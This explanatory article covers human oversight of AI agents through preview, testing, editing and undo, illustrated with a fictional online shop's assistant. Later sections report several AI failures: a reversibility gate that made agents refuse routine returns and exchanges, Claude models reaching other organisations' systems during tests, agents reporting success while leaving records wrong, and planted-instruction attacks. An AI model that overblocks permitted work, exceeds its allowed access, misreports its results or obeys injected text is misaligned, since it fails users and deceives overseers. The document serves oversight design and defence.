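# Human Oversight of Automated AI Functions: Preview, Test, Edit and Undo

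## What human oversight of an automated function means

Human oversight of an automated function is a person's ability to check, change or stop a task that software carries out for them, such as sorting mail or changing a database. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), a manual on building AI products by the Google research team PAIR, is a common starting point for designers. PAIR writes that even when designers choose to automate a task, "there should almost always be an option for human ...", and that the easy way to provide one is to let users "preview, test, edit, or undo" whatever the AI automates.

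This is professional advice, and outsiders can inspect only part of the evidence behind it. Google PAIR drew on academic research, industry experts, more than a hundred Google employees, and dozens of internal user studies whose details Google keeps private. The team revised the guidebook in 2021. The concern has lasted, since a newer list of its principles, reproduced by the online collection Design Principles FTW in *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), begins with the "appropriate level of user autonomy".

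### Which tasks to automate

Google PAIR suggests automating tasks that people are glad to give up. These include tasks they cannot do or have no time for, such as finding one value among thousands of spreadsheet rows. People also hand over work that is boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous, such as checking for a gas leak by smell when a sensor could do it. They prefer to keep a task when they enjoy it, when they feel personally responsible for the result, when the stakes are high, or when they have a picture in mind that they cannot put into words. For those tasks Google PAIR recommends augmentation, meaning software that helps a person do the work instead of doing it for them. Augmentation is also the better choice when the people who now do a job disagree on the correct way to do it.

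Google PAIR's guidebook describes the tasks that people happily delegate as ones that "don't require oversight", but soon afterwards asks for oversight of nearly all of them. The two statements are consistent if the guidebook means that people should have the "option" of oversight, whether or not they use it. A cook who uses the automatic setting on a rice cooker doesn't want to watch the rice, but still wants to be able to open the lid.

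### An example: the shop's assistant

Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives an AI agent access to the shop's mailbox and payment account. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, browsers or payment services. In a week, the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions. It archives 700 messages that seem to need no answer, sends 250 replies and pays 50 refunds. Two per cent of each kind are wrong, so 14 archived messages should have stayed in the inbox, 5 replies are bad and 1 refund was not owed.

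These figures are fictional, with equal error rates to keep the arithmetic simple. A real assistant might do much worse on refunds than on archiving.

By Google PAIR's criteria, some of the three jobs are better suited to automation than others. Archiving is dull, and most shopkeepers would agree on what belongs in the archive. Refunds involve money, which is one of the stakes that make people want to keep control. Replying to a longtime customer's complaint carries some personal obligation. The owner has automated all three anyway, and so has to decide how to oversee them.

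### When each control applies

The owner tests the function before putting it to use. She could run the assistant on last month's mail and see what it would have archived, without moving any messages. Google PAIR's chapter *Feedback + Control* suggests that a product should let people try an AI feature, or turn it off, when they first encounter it.

A preview shows the owner what the function is about to do, such as refund $40 to a certain customer. She can edit the action before it happens. If she sees that the customer returned only one item out of three, she can change the refund to $14. Undo lets her reverse some actions afterwards. She can move an archived message back to the inbox, but she cannot unsend a reply that the customer has read.

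A test shows the owner roughly how well the assistant performs in general, but not which of next week's 50 refunds will be wrong. Previewing and editing let her check and change an individual refund before it is issued. Undo helps only if she finds out that something went wrong, and she won't see any sign that a message was wrongly archived until the customer writes again or stops buying.

### Approving and supervising

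Google PAIR uses "human-in-the-loop" as another name for human oversight. In this broad sense, a human is in the loop wherever a person can check or change what an automated function does. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the phrase more narrowly, for a person who approves each decision before the system acts on it, and uses "human-on-the-loop" for a person who monitors the system in real time.

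Approving and supervising differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a shop owner must approve every refund, none go out while she is at lunch. If she supervises and can step in, they all go out in her absence, including any that the shop does not owe. Approving 1,000 actions a week at ten seconds each would also take her nearly three hours.

Many arrangements lie between these two, and engineers have ranked them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences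 while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only in risky situations specified in advance, and an observer monitors an agent that otherwise runs by itself.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with an agent that keeps the same model, tools and request, for research on the economic impact of generative AI, while only the user's role changes. A collaborator edits the agent's plan directly, while a consultant asks for changes and the agent rewrites the plan. Similarly, the shop's assistant could ask about every refund, or only about refunds above a certain sum, with the same model.

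Giving someone the job of approver does not make them able to do it. Open Practice Library, in *Human in the loop*, advises organisations to give reviewers the authority and time to reject what the AI produces, and warns that review is meaningless if the reviewer feels pressure to rubber-stamp or lacks the expertise to judge. Human oversight also assumes that people make better decisions than the AI, which Axios questioned in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). People don't always decide better. For example, an owner who misremembers her own returns policy will refuse refunds that the assistant correctly proposed.

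### Where the controls come from

The idea that users should be able to undo actions is older than AI assistants. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, first published his list of rules for interface design in 1985. In the current version, which the University of Maryland hosts as *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, the sixth rule is "Permit easy reversal of actions". Shneiderman says that reversal relieves anxiety, because users know that they can repair a mistake, and encourages them to explore options they have not tried. He adds that the unit of reversal may be one action, a whole data-entry task or a group of actions. The rules mainly concern actions that users take themselves and therefore usually know about, whereas the shop's owner may not know what the assistant archived this morning.

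By the late 1990s researchers were arguing over whether to improve the tools that people operate by hand or to build agents that act for them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted to do both. Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out twelve principles for software in which either the user or the system can take the next step, and illustrated them with LookOut, an assistant for email and calendars. LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate how likely it was that the reader of a message wanted to schedule something. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time, filled in an appointment and displayed the result for the user to edit and save. In manual mode, users could hold the cursor over LookOut's icon to preview a summary of what LookOut would do. When it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened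 the calendar at the likely week, because Horvitz preferred "doing less" correctly to a bad guess that the user would have to undo.

Horvitz also worked out when such software should act, ask or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *b* be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, if the user does want it, and *c* the cost of acting, compared with waiting, if the user does not. Acting is then better than waiting when

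*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Horvitz writes the condition with four separate utilities, but it is equivalent. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should act only when it is more than 90% sure that the user wants the action. The software can also ask first. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking before a welcome action wastes a little of the user's time. This typically produces two thresholds. The software waits below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. LookOut's users could set both thresholds themselves. The paper includes data from several users on the best moment to offer help, but it doesn't compare people working with and without LookOut, so the case for the principles rests mostly on reasoning.

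Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), by a Microsoft group that included Horvitz, condensed 168 recommendations from the field into 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. Guideline 8 is to make unwanted help easy to dismiss. Guideline 9 is to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong, and guideline 17 is to provide global controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves. In an early round, some evaluators confused guidelines 9 and 17, treating a change of settings as a correction, so the team added the word "global". The shop's owner needs to be able to correct a refund the assistant has already paid and also to switch refunds off so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

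Forty-nine design practitioners then looked for the guidelines at work in 20 popular products to judge whether each guideline was relevant and clear. The study did not measure whether products that follow guideline 9 leave their users with fewer uncorrected errors.

In *Pattern 9C*, Microsoft applies the ninth guideline to undo. The designer should first tell the user that the system has changed something, then provide a way to reverse the change. Shneiderman's users mostly didn't need the first step. Microsoft also cautions that repeated corrections can take people more effort than doing the task themselves, in which case the designer should consider disabling the feature.

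Of the four, testing has the least precedent in design guidelines. None of Shneiderman's eight rules, Horvitz's twelve principles or the 18 Microsoft guidelines is about letting users try a function out before they rely on it. Google PAIR grouped testing with the other three in a guidebook it published on 8 May 2019, the same week that Amershi and colleagues' paper on the Microsoft guidelines appeared at a conference in Glasgow.

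### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Each of these controls needs a person who pays attention, and automation makes that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about decision software in hiring, includes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong proposal, as when the owner approves the refund that the shop did not owe. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a complaint sits in the archive and nobody looks for it.

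Professional training does not remove the bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised controlled trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions could apply to the shop owner at closing time. The owner sees 49 correct actions for every wrong one, so checking rarely reveals an error, and people who face many approval requests approve most of them unread.

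People can trust automation too much or too little, so simply trusting an assistant less is not the remedy. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in its separate functions, which matters for an assistant that might be excellent at sorting mail and poor at working out refunds.

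In their account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. How much people rely on a system can differ from how much they trust it, because workload and lack of time also affect what they do. An owner who approves 50 refunds in a minute may trust the assistant completely, or she may have a queue at the counter, and the approvals look the same in the log either way.

With the shop's invented figures, calibrated trust means expecting about one action in fifty to be wrong in each of the three jobs. The owner can trust the assistant as much with refunds as with the archive, but she has reason to watch the refunds more closely, because a customer may not return money refunded by mistake, while she can move a misfiled message back to the inbox in a second.

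## Deciding which actions need which control

To choose controls, the shop's owner first lists every action the assistant can take. The list has to cover everything the tools permit as well as the jobs she had in mind, since software that can archive a message can often delete or forward one too. She then rates each action by how much harm a mistake would do and how far she could reverse it.

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a business automation company, chose controls for an agent that replaced the company's IT ticketing software. IMDA first issued the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be,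 whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. Dayos keeps the agent away from the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos chose the right control for each type of ticket.

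### Why harm and reversibility are separate questions

IMDA lists high-stakes actions and irreversible actions as separate grounds for requiring approval, and an action can be one without the other. Sending an email that thanks a customer for her order is irreversible but harmless. Archiving a message is easy to reverse, but if the message warned that one of the shop's products had burned someone, leaving it archived for a month could be disastrous.

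Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a gate that considers only reversibility. Before an agent changes anything, the gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. They ran it with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task-completion score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. In retail, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, while the gate blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods and 103 exchanges. Returns and exchanges are routine requests, and Kang and colleagues think these refusals plausibly explain the lower scores.

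The researchers did not record which blocked actions would have done harm, so the experiment can't show how much the refusals improved safety. The gains on airline tasks are also hard to attribute to the analysis of reversibility, because in a follow-up test with one model, a version of the gate that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full version.

A policy that considers only severity can miss successful attacks. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several approval policies to 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. In 29 runs, they could link the attacker's success to a particular action. Asking only about high-severity actions would have paused 9 of the 29, and asking before every change to data would have paused 18. Their own policy, which combines reversibility with a record of what the agent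 has already read, would have paused all 29. It would have caught the 11 that the data-change policy missed only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. It would also have required more attention from users, with 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,087 under the high-severity policy.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a default policy for each. The shop examples here are additions.

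| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading a message |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be restored exactly | Act, then notify | Archiving a message |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or act within an agreed budget | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
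| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Paying a refund that only the customer can send back |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation | Sending a reply |

An action passes the test for R1, exact restoration, if it meets three conditions. A version history or a snapshot (a copy saved before the action) must fully record the earlier state. The person or agent restoring that state must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Archiving meets all three conditions. A refund meets only the first, because it appears in the payment log but the owner can't take the money back by herself and the customer has already received it.

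The owner can sometimes move an action into R1 by arranging a snapshot. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the software must confirm that the snapshot exists before the action runs. If the snapshot fails, the action keeps its original class. A snapshot cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. Even for a private file, restoring the old copy can erase later work, as Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments showed.

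The classes also conflict with some of Dayos's ratings. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3. An administrator can withdraw access quickly, but someone who should never have had it may already have read the files.

### One tool, several classes

A tool's name doesn't determine its class, because the effect depends on the arguments, the details the agent fills in when it uses the tool. A file editor changes nothing when it runs with its preview option, but rewrites the file without it. If the shop's assistant uses its email tool to send the owner a summary, no outsider receives anything, but a message to a customer belongs in R4.

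Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for narrow, clearly defined uses. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the higher class applies, and a tool that the system does not recognise counts as R4. They warn against lowering a class just because a command looks harmless. For example, a database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. An AI model that helped with their review made a similar mistake when it proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, having missed an option that writes the results to a file.

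Their software gave the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules. Because they derived the expected answers from the same rules, the checks show that the software follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

### How far people and labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4, the irreversible class. These labels are drafts written with the help of AI.

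MCP also lets toolmakers label their tools with hints such as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (the tool reaches outside systems). Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two, and the result differed from their own classification for 118 tools. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 of these and a laxer one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints translates into R2.

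If an owner wants to approve everything from R2 upwards, using the makers' hints instead of the registry's labels would add an approval request for 41 tools and remove one for 20, a change for 61 tools in total. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint although the registry puts them in R4. The registry is itself a draft, so the 118 disagreements between it and the hints are not necessarily errors by the makers.

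A human review of 150 tools did little to settle the disagreement. The reviewer, Sufi, is one of the paper's two authors, and for most of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. He rated 148 tools and matched the registry on 75, about half, which is weak agreement, especially from someone who was not independent of the project. He chose a higher class for 67 of the others and a lower one for 6.

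Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The review matched the registry on 58 of the 68 tools it puts in R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 rated tools in R1 to R3. Sufi left only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class. The sample contained every available R1 and R2 tool, which lowered overall agreement. Weighting the classes as they occur in the registry would raise it to about 74%. Someone building controls can probably rely on the distinction between reading data and changing it, but should treat a claim that an action is restorable as unproven until somebody has tried to restore it.

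### A similar taxonomy, built for changes of mind

A few months earlier, in April, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) had proposed four classes for a different purpose. The aim was to work out how disruptive it is when a user changes a request while an agent is working on it.

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world as it was. (The name is unusual. In computing, an idempotent action is one that has the same effect done twice as done once, and it may well change something.)
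- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. If *a* is the action and *a*⁻¹ its inverse, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves everything as it was before.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

If the new request conflicts with something the agent has done, an idempotent action needs no correction, and a reversible one can be undone by running its inverse. A compensable action carries a penalty that no planning can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. Zhai and colleagues present this as a proved proposition, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful in practice because it directs attention to the tools. A more capable agent still can't unsend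 an email, but a designer can add a cancellation step or postpone irreversible steps until the end of the job.

They also ran an experiment with simulated tools, in which the user contradicted the agent just after its first compensable or irreversible action. For instance, the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user now wanted an outdoor barbecue. One method, which went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action, threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The results were of similar quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, as scored by an AI judge). The first method's results averaged 3.70 when every tool was idempotent or reversible, and between 2.84 and 3.06 when some were not.

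The two taxonomies classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to an outsider in R4, because the recipient has read it. Which classification is more useful depends on the message. If the assistant tells a customer the wrong delivery date, a second email largely repairs the mistake. If it sends her another customer's home address, a second email can't undo the disclosure.

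### When asking first is worth the cost

Under the default policy for R4, a person would have to authorise all 250 of the shop's weekly replies, including simple thank-yous. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the owner needs to estimate how much harm mistakes would do and how much her own attention is worth.

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *L* the loss that remains after any undo. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Now suppose that a person looks first, at a cost of *c*, and stops a share *d* of the wrong actions. This share is the catch rate. The expected cost is then *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. Asking first is cheaper when

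*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Unlike Horvitz's thresholds for acting and asking, this rule allows for a person who looks and still misses the mistake. Some recent models leave that possibility out. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best moments for a user to check a long task, assuming that a user who checks a step judges it correctly. In the paper's own preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

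For the shop, *p* is 0.02 and *c* is $0.25, which pays for 30 seconds of the owner's time at $30 an hour. Suppose a wrong refund loses $80, a bad reply costs $10 in goodwill and extra work, and a wrongly archived message costs $0.50 on average once the owner has moved it back. The table compares a good reviewer, who catches 90% of errors, with a poor one, who catches 13.6%. The lower rate comes from research on approving single actions. The other figures are illustrative.

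| Action | Loss per error (*L*) | Prevented per look, *d* = 0.9 | Prevented per look, *d* = 0.136 | Cost per look (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $80 | $1.44 | $0.22 | $0.25 |
| Reply | $10 | $0.18 | $0.03 | $0.25 |
| Archived message | $0.50 | $0.009 | $0.001 | $0.25 |

If all 50 refunds are for $80, checking them costs $12.50 a week. The checks are worthwhile with a good reviewer, who prevents an average loss of $72 a week, but not with a poor one, who prevents only $10.88. The reviewer's catch rate also determines where to set the limit for automatic refunds. Review saves more than it costs for refunds above about $14 with the good reviewer and above about $92 with the poor one.

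Reviewing replies and archiving would not be worth the cost, even if the reviewer caught every mistake. Each review costs 25 cents but would prevent a loss of only 20 cents per reply and one cent per archived message. Cheaper controls are better for both. The assistant could hold each reply for a few minutes before sending it, so that the owner can cancel it if she notices a problem. If the delay let her stop one bad reply in five, it would save $10 a week without her having to read all 250. Undo is enough for archiving, provided she has a way to find misfiled messages.

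### Estimating the numbers

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates three burdens of human review: the delay to the task, the interruption to the person and the time the person needs to answer. The shop's $0.25 covers only the answering time. A refund request that pulls the owner away from a customer at the counter is more disruptive than the same request in a batch at the end of the day, but batching makes the people who are owed refunds wait.

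The catch rate and the cost are also connected, since a longer look finds more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of the time that AI saves, borrows a formula from the theory of search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within a time *V* is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong refunds in 30 seconds has a *κ* of about 13 seconds. On the same curve, a catch rate of 13.6% corresponds to a glance of about two seconds, which costs less than two cents. So if the owner misses errors only because she hurries, checking refunds still pays, though it would pay far better if she slowed down. The reversal in the example applies to a reviewer who spends the full 30 seconds and misses most errors anyway, perhaps because the request doesn't show which items the customer returned. Adding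 that information would help more than removing the check.

It takes many checks to learn that *p* is low. After *k* checks that find no errors, the owner can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*k*. A week of 50 faultless refunds therefore shows only that the rate is below about 6%. In Lijo's example, where a missed error takes ten hours to put right, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%, and establishing that takes 352 clean checks in a row. If the owner has to guess, she should guess high, because in Lijo's model underestimating the error rate tenfold can cause nearly five times the loss of overestimating it tenfold.

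### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores false refusals, which are correct actions that the reviewer stops. Let *f* be the share of correct actions that she stops and *B* the loss from each. Asking first then pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* > *c*.

Because 98% of the shop's refunds are correct, even a small false refusal rate *f* matters. If refusing a customer who is owed money costs $10, and the good reviewer refuses 5% of correct refunds, the benefit of each look falls from $1.44 to $0.95. Above a rate of about 12%, the shop would do better without her.

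Expected loss also gives little weight to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50,000 adds only five cents to an action's expected loss, but the shop might not survive it. Errors can also repeat. An assistant that misreads the returns policy could pay dozens of wrong refunds in an afternoon. A fixed limit on the total protects against both problems better than asking for approval of each payment. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's framework, uses such a limit for its payroll agent. The human resources director sets a maximum for the combined bank transfer before each monthly run, and the system blocks anything outside the authorised terms.

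Finally, the owner will tend to count only her own losses. A reply that reveals a customer's address to a stranger may cost the shop nothing but put the customer in danger. She could include that harm in *L*, but she would have to guess its monetary value. For disclosures, it is safer to let the reversibility class override the calculation and require approval for any reply that contains someone else's personal details, even though the calculation alone would let the average reply go out unread.

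## Testing a function before it acts for real

The rule for when to ask depends on an error rate that the shop's owner doesn't yet know. Testing lets her estimate it before the mistakes affect customers. She can use five kinds of test, listed here from least to most realistic: a dry run, a sandbox with fake data, a replay of past cases, a period in which the assistant runs alongside her without acting, and a release to a small share of real cases.

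### Dry runs

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Engineers routinely do this with Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and databases to match a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's manual page *terraform plan command*, the dry run reads the current state of whatever already exists, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. An engineer who meant to resize one server can stop if the list also includes deleting a database.

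The list of planned changes can go out of date. HashiCorp warns that if someone changes the system after the plan is made, the final effect may differ from it, so engineers should check the plan again just before applying it.

A dry run of the shop's assistant might list 140 messages to archive, 50 replies to send and 10 refunds to pay. The owner would notice a $400 refund on a $40 order. She wouldn't find out whether the payment service would accept the refund, or what the assistant would do once a customer wrote back, because a dry run stops before anything happens. A language model may also produce a different list when it reads the same mail again, so the software should carry out the saved list she checked, as Terraform can do with a saved plan.

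### Sandboxes with fake data

In a sandbox, the agent's actions take effect on invented records in an isolated copy of the system. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents that work for a payment-card service, makes 100 copies of the service and fills each with one invented customer and matching card records. A simulated caller then phones the agent. When the agent looks up the caller's records, the lookup may fail or return information that contradicts what the caller said.

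A sandbox lets testers create events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as an email with hidden instructions to refund a stranger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends two sandboxes, one for testing whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another for testing whether someone can induce it to bypass its restrictions.

Fake systems tend to be more orderly than real ones. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) made tool calls fail at random, and a 10% failure rate noticeably lowered performance on tasks of every length and difficulty. If the shop's fake payment service never times out, the owner won't see that the assistant pays a refund twice after a timeout. Sometimes a language model simulates the tools, and it may then invent behaviour that the real system wouldn't show. *SpecOps* (2026) gives this as a reason to test agents in real software.

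A sandbox also has to be isolated from live systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The shop would run a similar risk if its test copy of the assistant still had the password to the live payment account.

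### Replay and running beside the owner

In a replay, the assistant works through real past cases and the owner compares its decisions with her own. Last month's mail would give her about 200 refunds, along with awkward messages that nobody would think to invent, such as one complaint about three different orders. But a replay can't show how a customer would have responded to a different message. If the assistant asks for a photo of a broken cup, and the owner never asked for one, there is no reply to continue from. Her own past decisions may also have been wrong, and mail from a quiet February would include few of the problems that come up in December.

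She should hold back some of the old mail for a final test. If she rewrites the assistant's instructions to fix the mistakes she finds, the new version will look better than it is when she tests it on the same messages. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) requires testers to freeze each new version before they draw the cases for its final test. If they use the results to change it again, they need new cases.

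The assistant can run alongside the owner, reading today's mail and recording what it would do while she does the work herself. This tests it on current products and prices, and shows whether it can read the live systems correctly. She should decide on each refund before she looks at its proposal, because automation bias could otherwise lead her to agree with it too often. Where they disagree, either could be wrong. The method saves her no time during the test, and it doesn't show her how customers would respond to the assistant's replies.

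### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assistant gets a share *p* of refunds wrong and its errors are independent. The chance that *n* refunds in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 2% are wrong, an owner who tests one week's 50 refunds has a 36% chance of seeing no errors, because 0.98^50 is about 0.36.

The 95% limit of roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean checks comes from the same formula. It is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

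(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Solving for *p* then gives about 3/*n*.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if 2% are wrong | Weeks of the shop's refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 36% | 1 |
| 150 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% | 6 |

So 300 clean trials support the claim "below 1%". A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

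The rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the assistant will meet. Running the same 15 messages 20 times each also makes 300 trials, but they mostly show how the assistant handles those 15 messages.

There can be a large difference between passing a task once and passing it every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI models 507 simulated office and customer-service tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of all attempts, and it passed all 20 on 47.5% of the tasks. If every attempt had carried the same independent chance of success, it would have passed all 20 on fewer than one task in 3,000. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the other tasks, and repeating a task it had passed would have revealed little about them. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was much less consistent. It solved 89% of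 the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a single success was a poor guide to the next attempt.

The owner needs to test a variety of messages to find the kinds the assistant can't handle, and to repeat some of them to find the kinds it handles only sometimes.

### What simulated workplaces have shown

Researchers began testing agents with simulated tools before agents were in common use. In ToolEmu, an early example by Ruan and colleagues, a language model imitates the tools, so testers don't have to build a working copy of each one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. Of the failures that ToolEmu identified, 68.8% were real-world risks and the rest were false alarms.

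Later tests rely more on working software. OpenAgentSafety gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging program inside isolated containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that carried a safety risk, even when the user's request was harmless. Li, Fung and colleagues see the gap between this result and ToolEmu's as a sign that less realistic tests make agents look safer. They attribute this partly to the fact that an agent that can't complete a task can't complete its harmful part either. Their interpretation is plausible, but the two tests differ in tasks, models and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

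Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 safety tests and found that 34 use sandboxes with limited realism. Of the 40, 24 report only safety and don't measure whether the agent did its job, so an assistant that never refunds anyone would do well on such a test. They also ran twelve models on four of the tests and found no sign that the four rankings agreed. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models when users asked for something harmful, but every attack succeeded against it in a test that planted instructions in the data it read. A good score on one safety test is therefore weak evidence about a different risk.

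Li, Ko and colleagues used tasks closer to the shop's work. Their sandbox, ThinkingBox, starts each attempt from the same records. An AI model plays the customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them. When the conversation ends, the software checks the databases, and the attempt passes only if they contain every required change and no others. The agent can take any route to that result.

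Checking the records catches errors that a reader of the conversation would miss. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failures involved trouble with tools, such as an agent that didn't recover from a failed lookup and sometimes carried on as if it had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a change but left the records wrong, in some cases while reporting success. A shop owner testing a refund assistant should therefore compare its replies with the payment log, because a message confirming a refund doesn't prove that the right customer received it.

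### What the owner has to test herself

A developer can test an assistant on thousands of invented cases and break its tools on purpose. The owner can't easily do either, but she has the real mail and knows which exceptions she makes to her own returns policy.

Results from one kind of work often don't carry over to another. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of attempts in retail and 50% in travel bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance. Even the retail score comes from an imaginary shop with a 945-word policy and 86 rows of data, where customers cooperate and never change their minds. A real shop also has to handle duplicate accounts, half-finished orders and customers who falsely claim that items arrived broken.

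Developers and researchers ran all of these experiments, so they don't show whether ordinary users would test an assistant or which errors they would find. An owner who reads a sample of proposed replies will probably notice a rude tone or a wrong price. She is less likely to notice that a message is missing because the assistant archived it. A useful test would make her check the archived messages too.

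### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts what an agent will do in real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Whether it will is uncertain for any software, and more so for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

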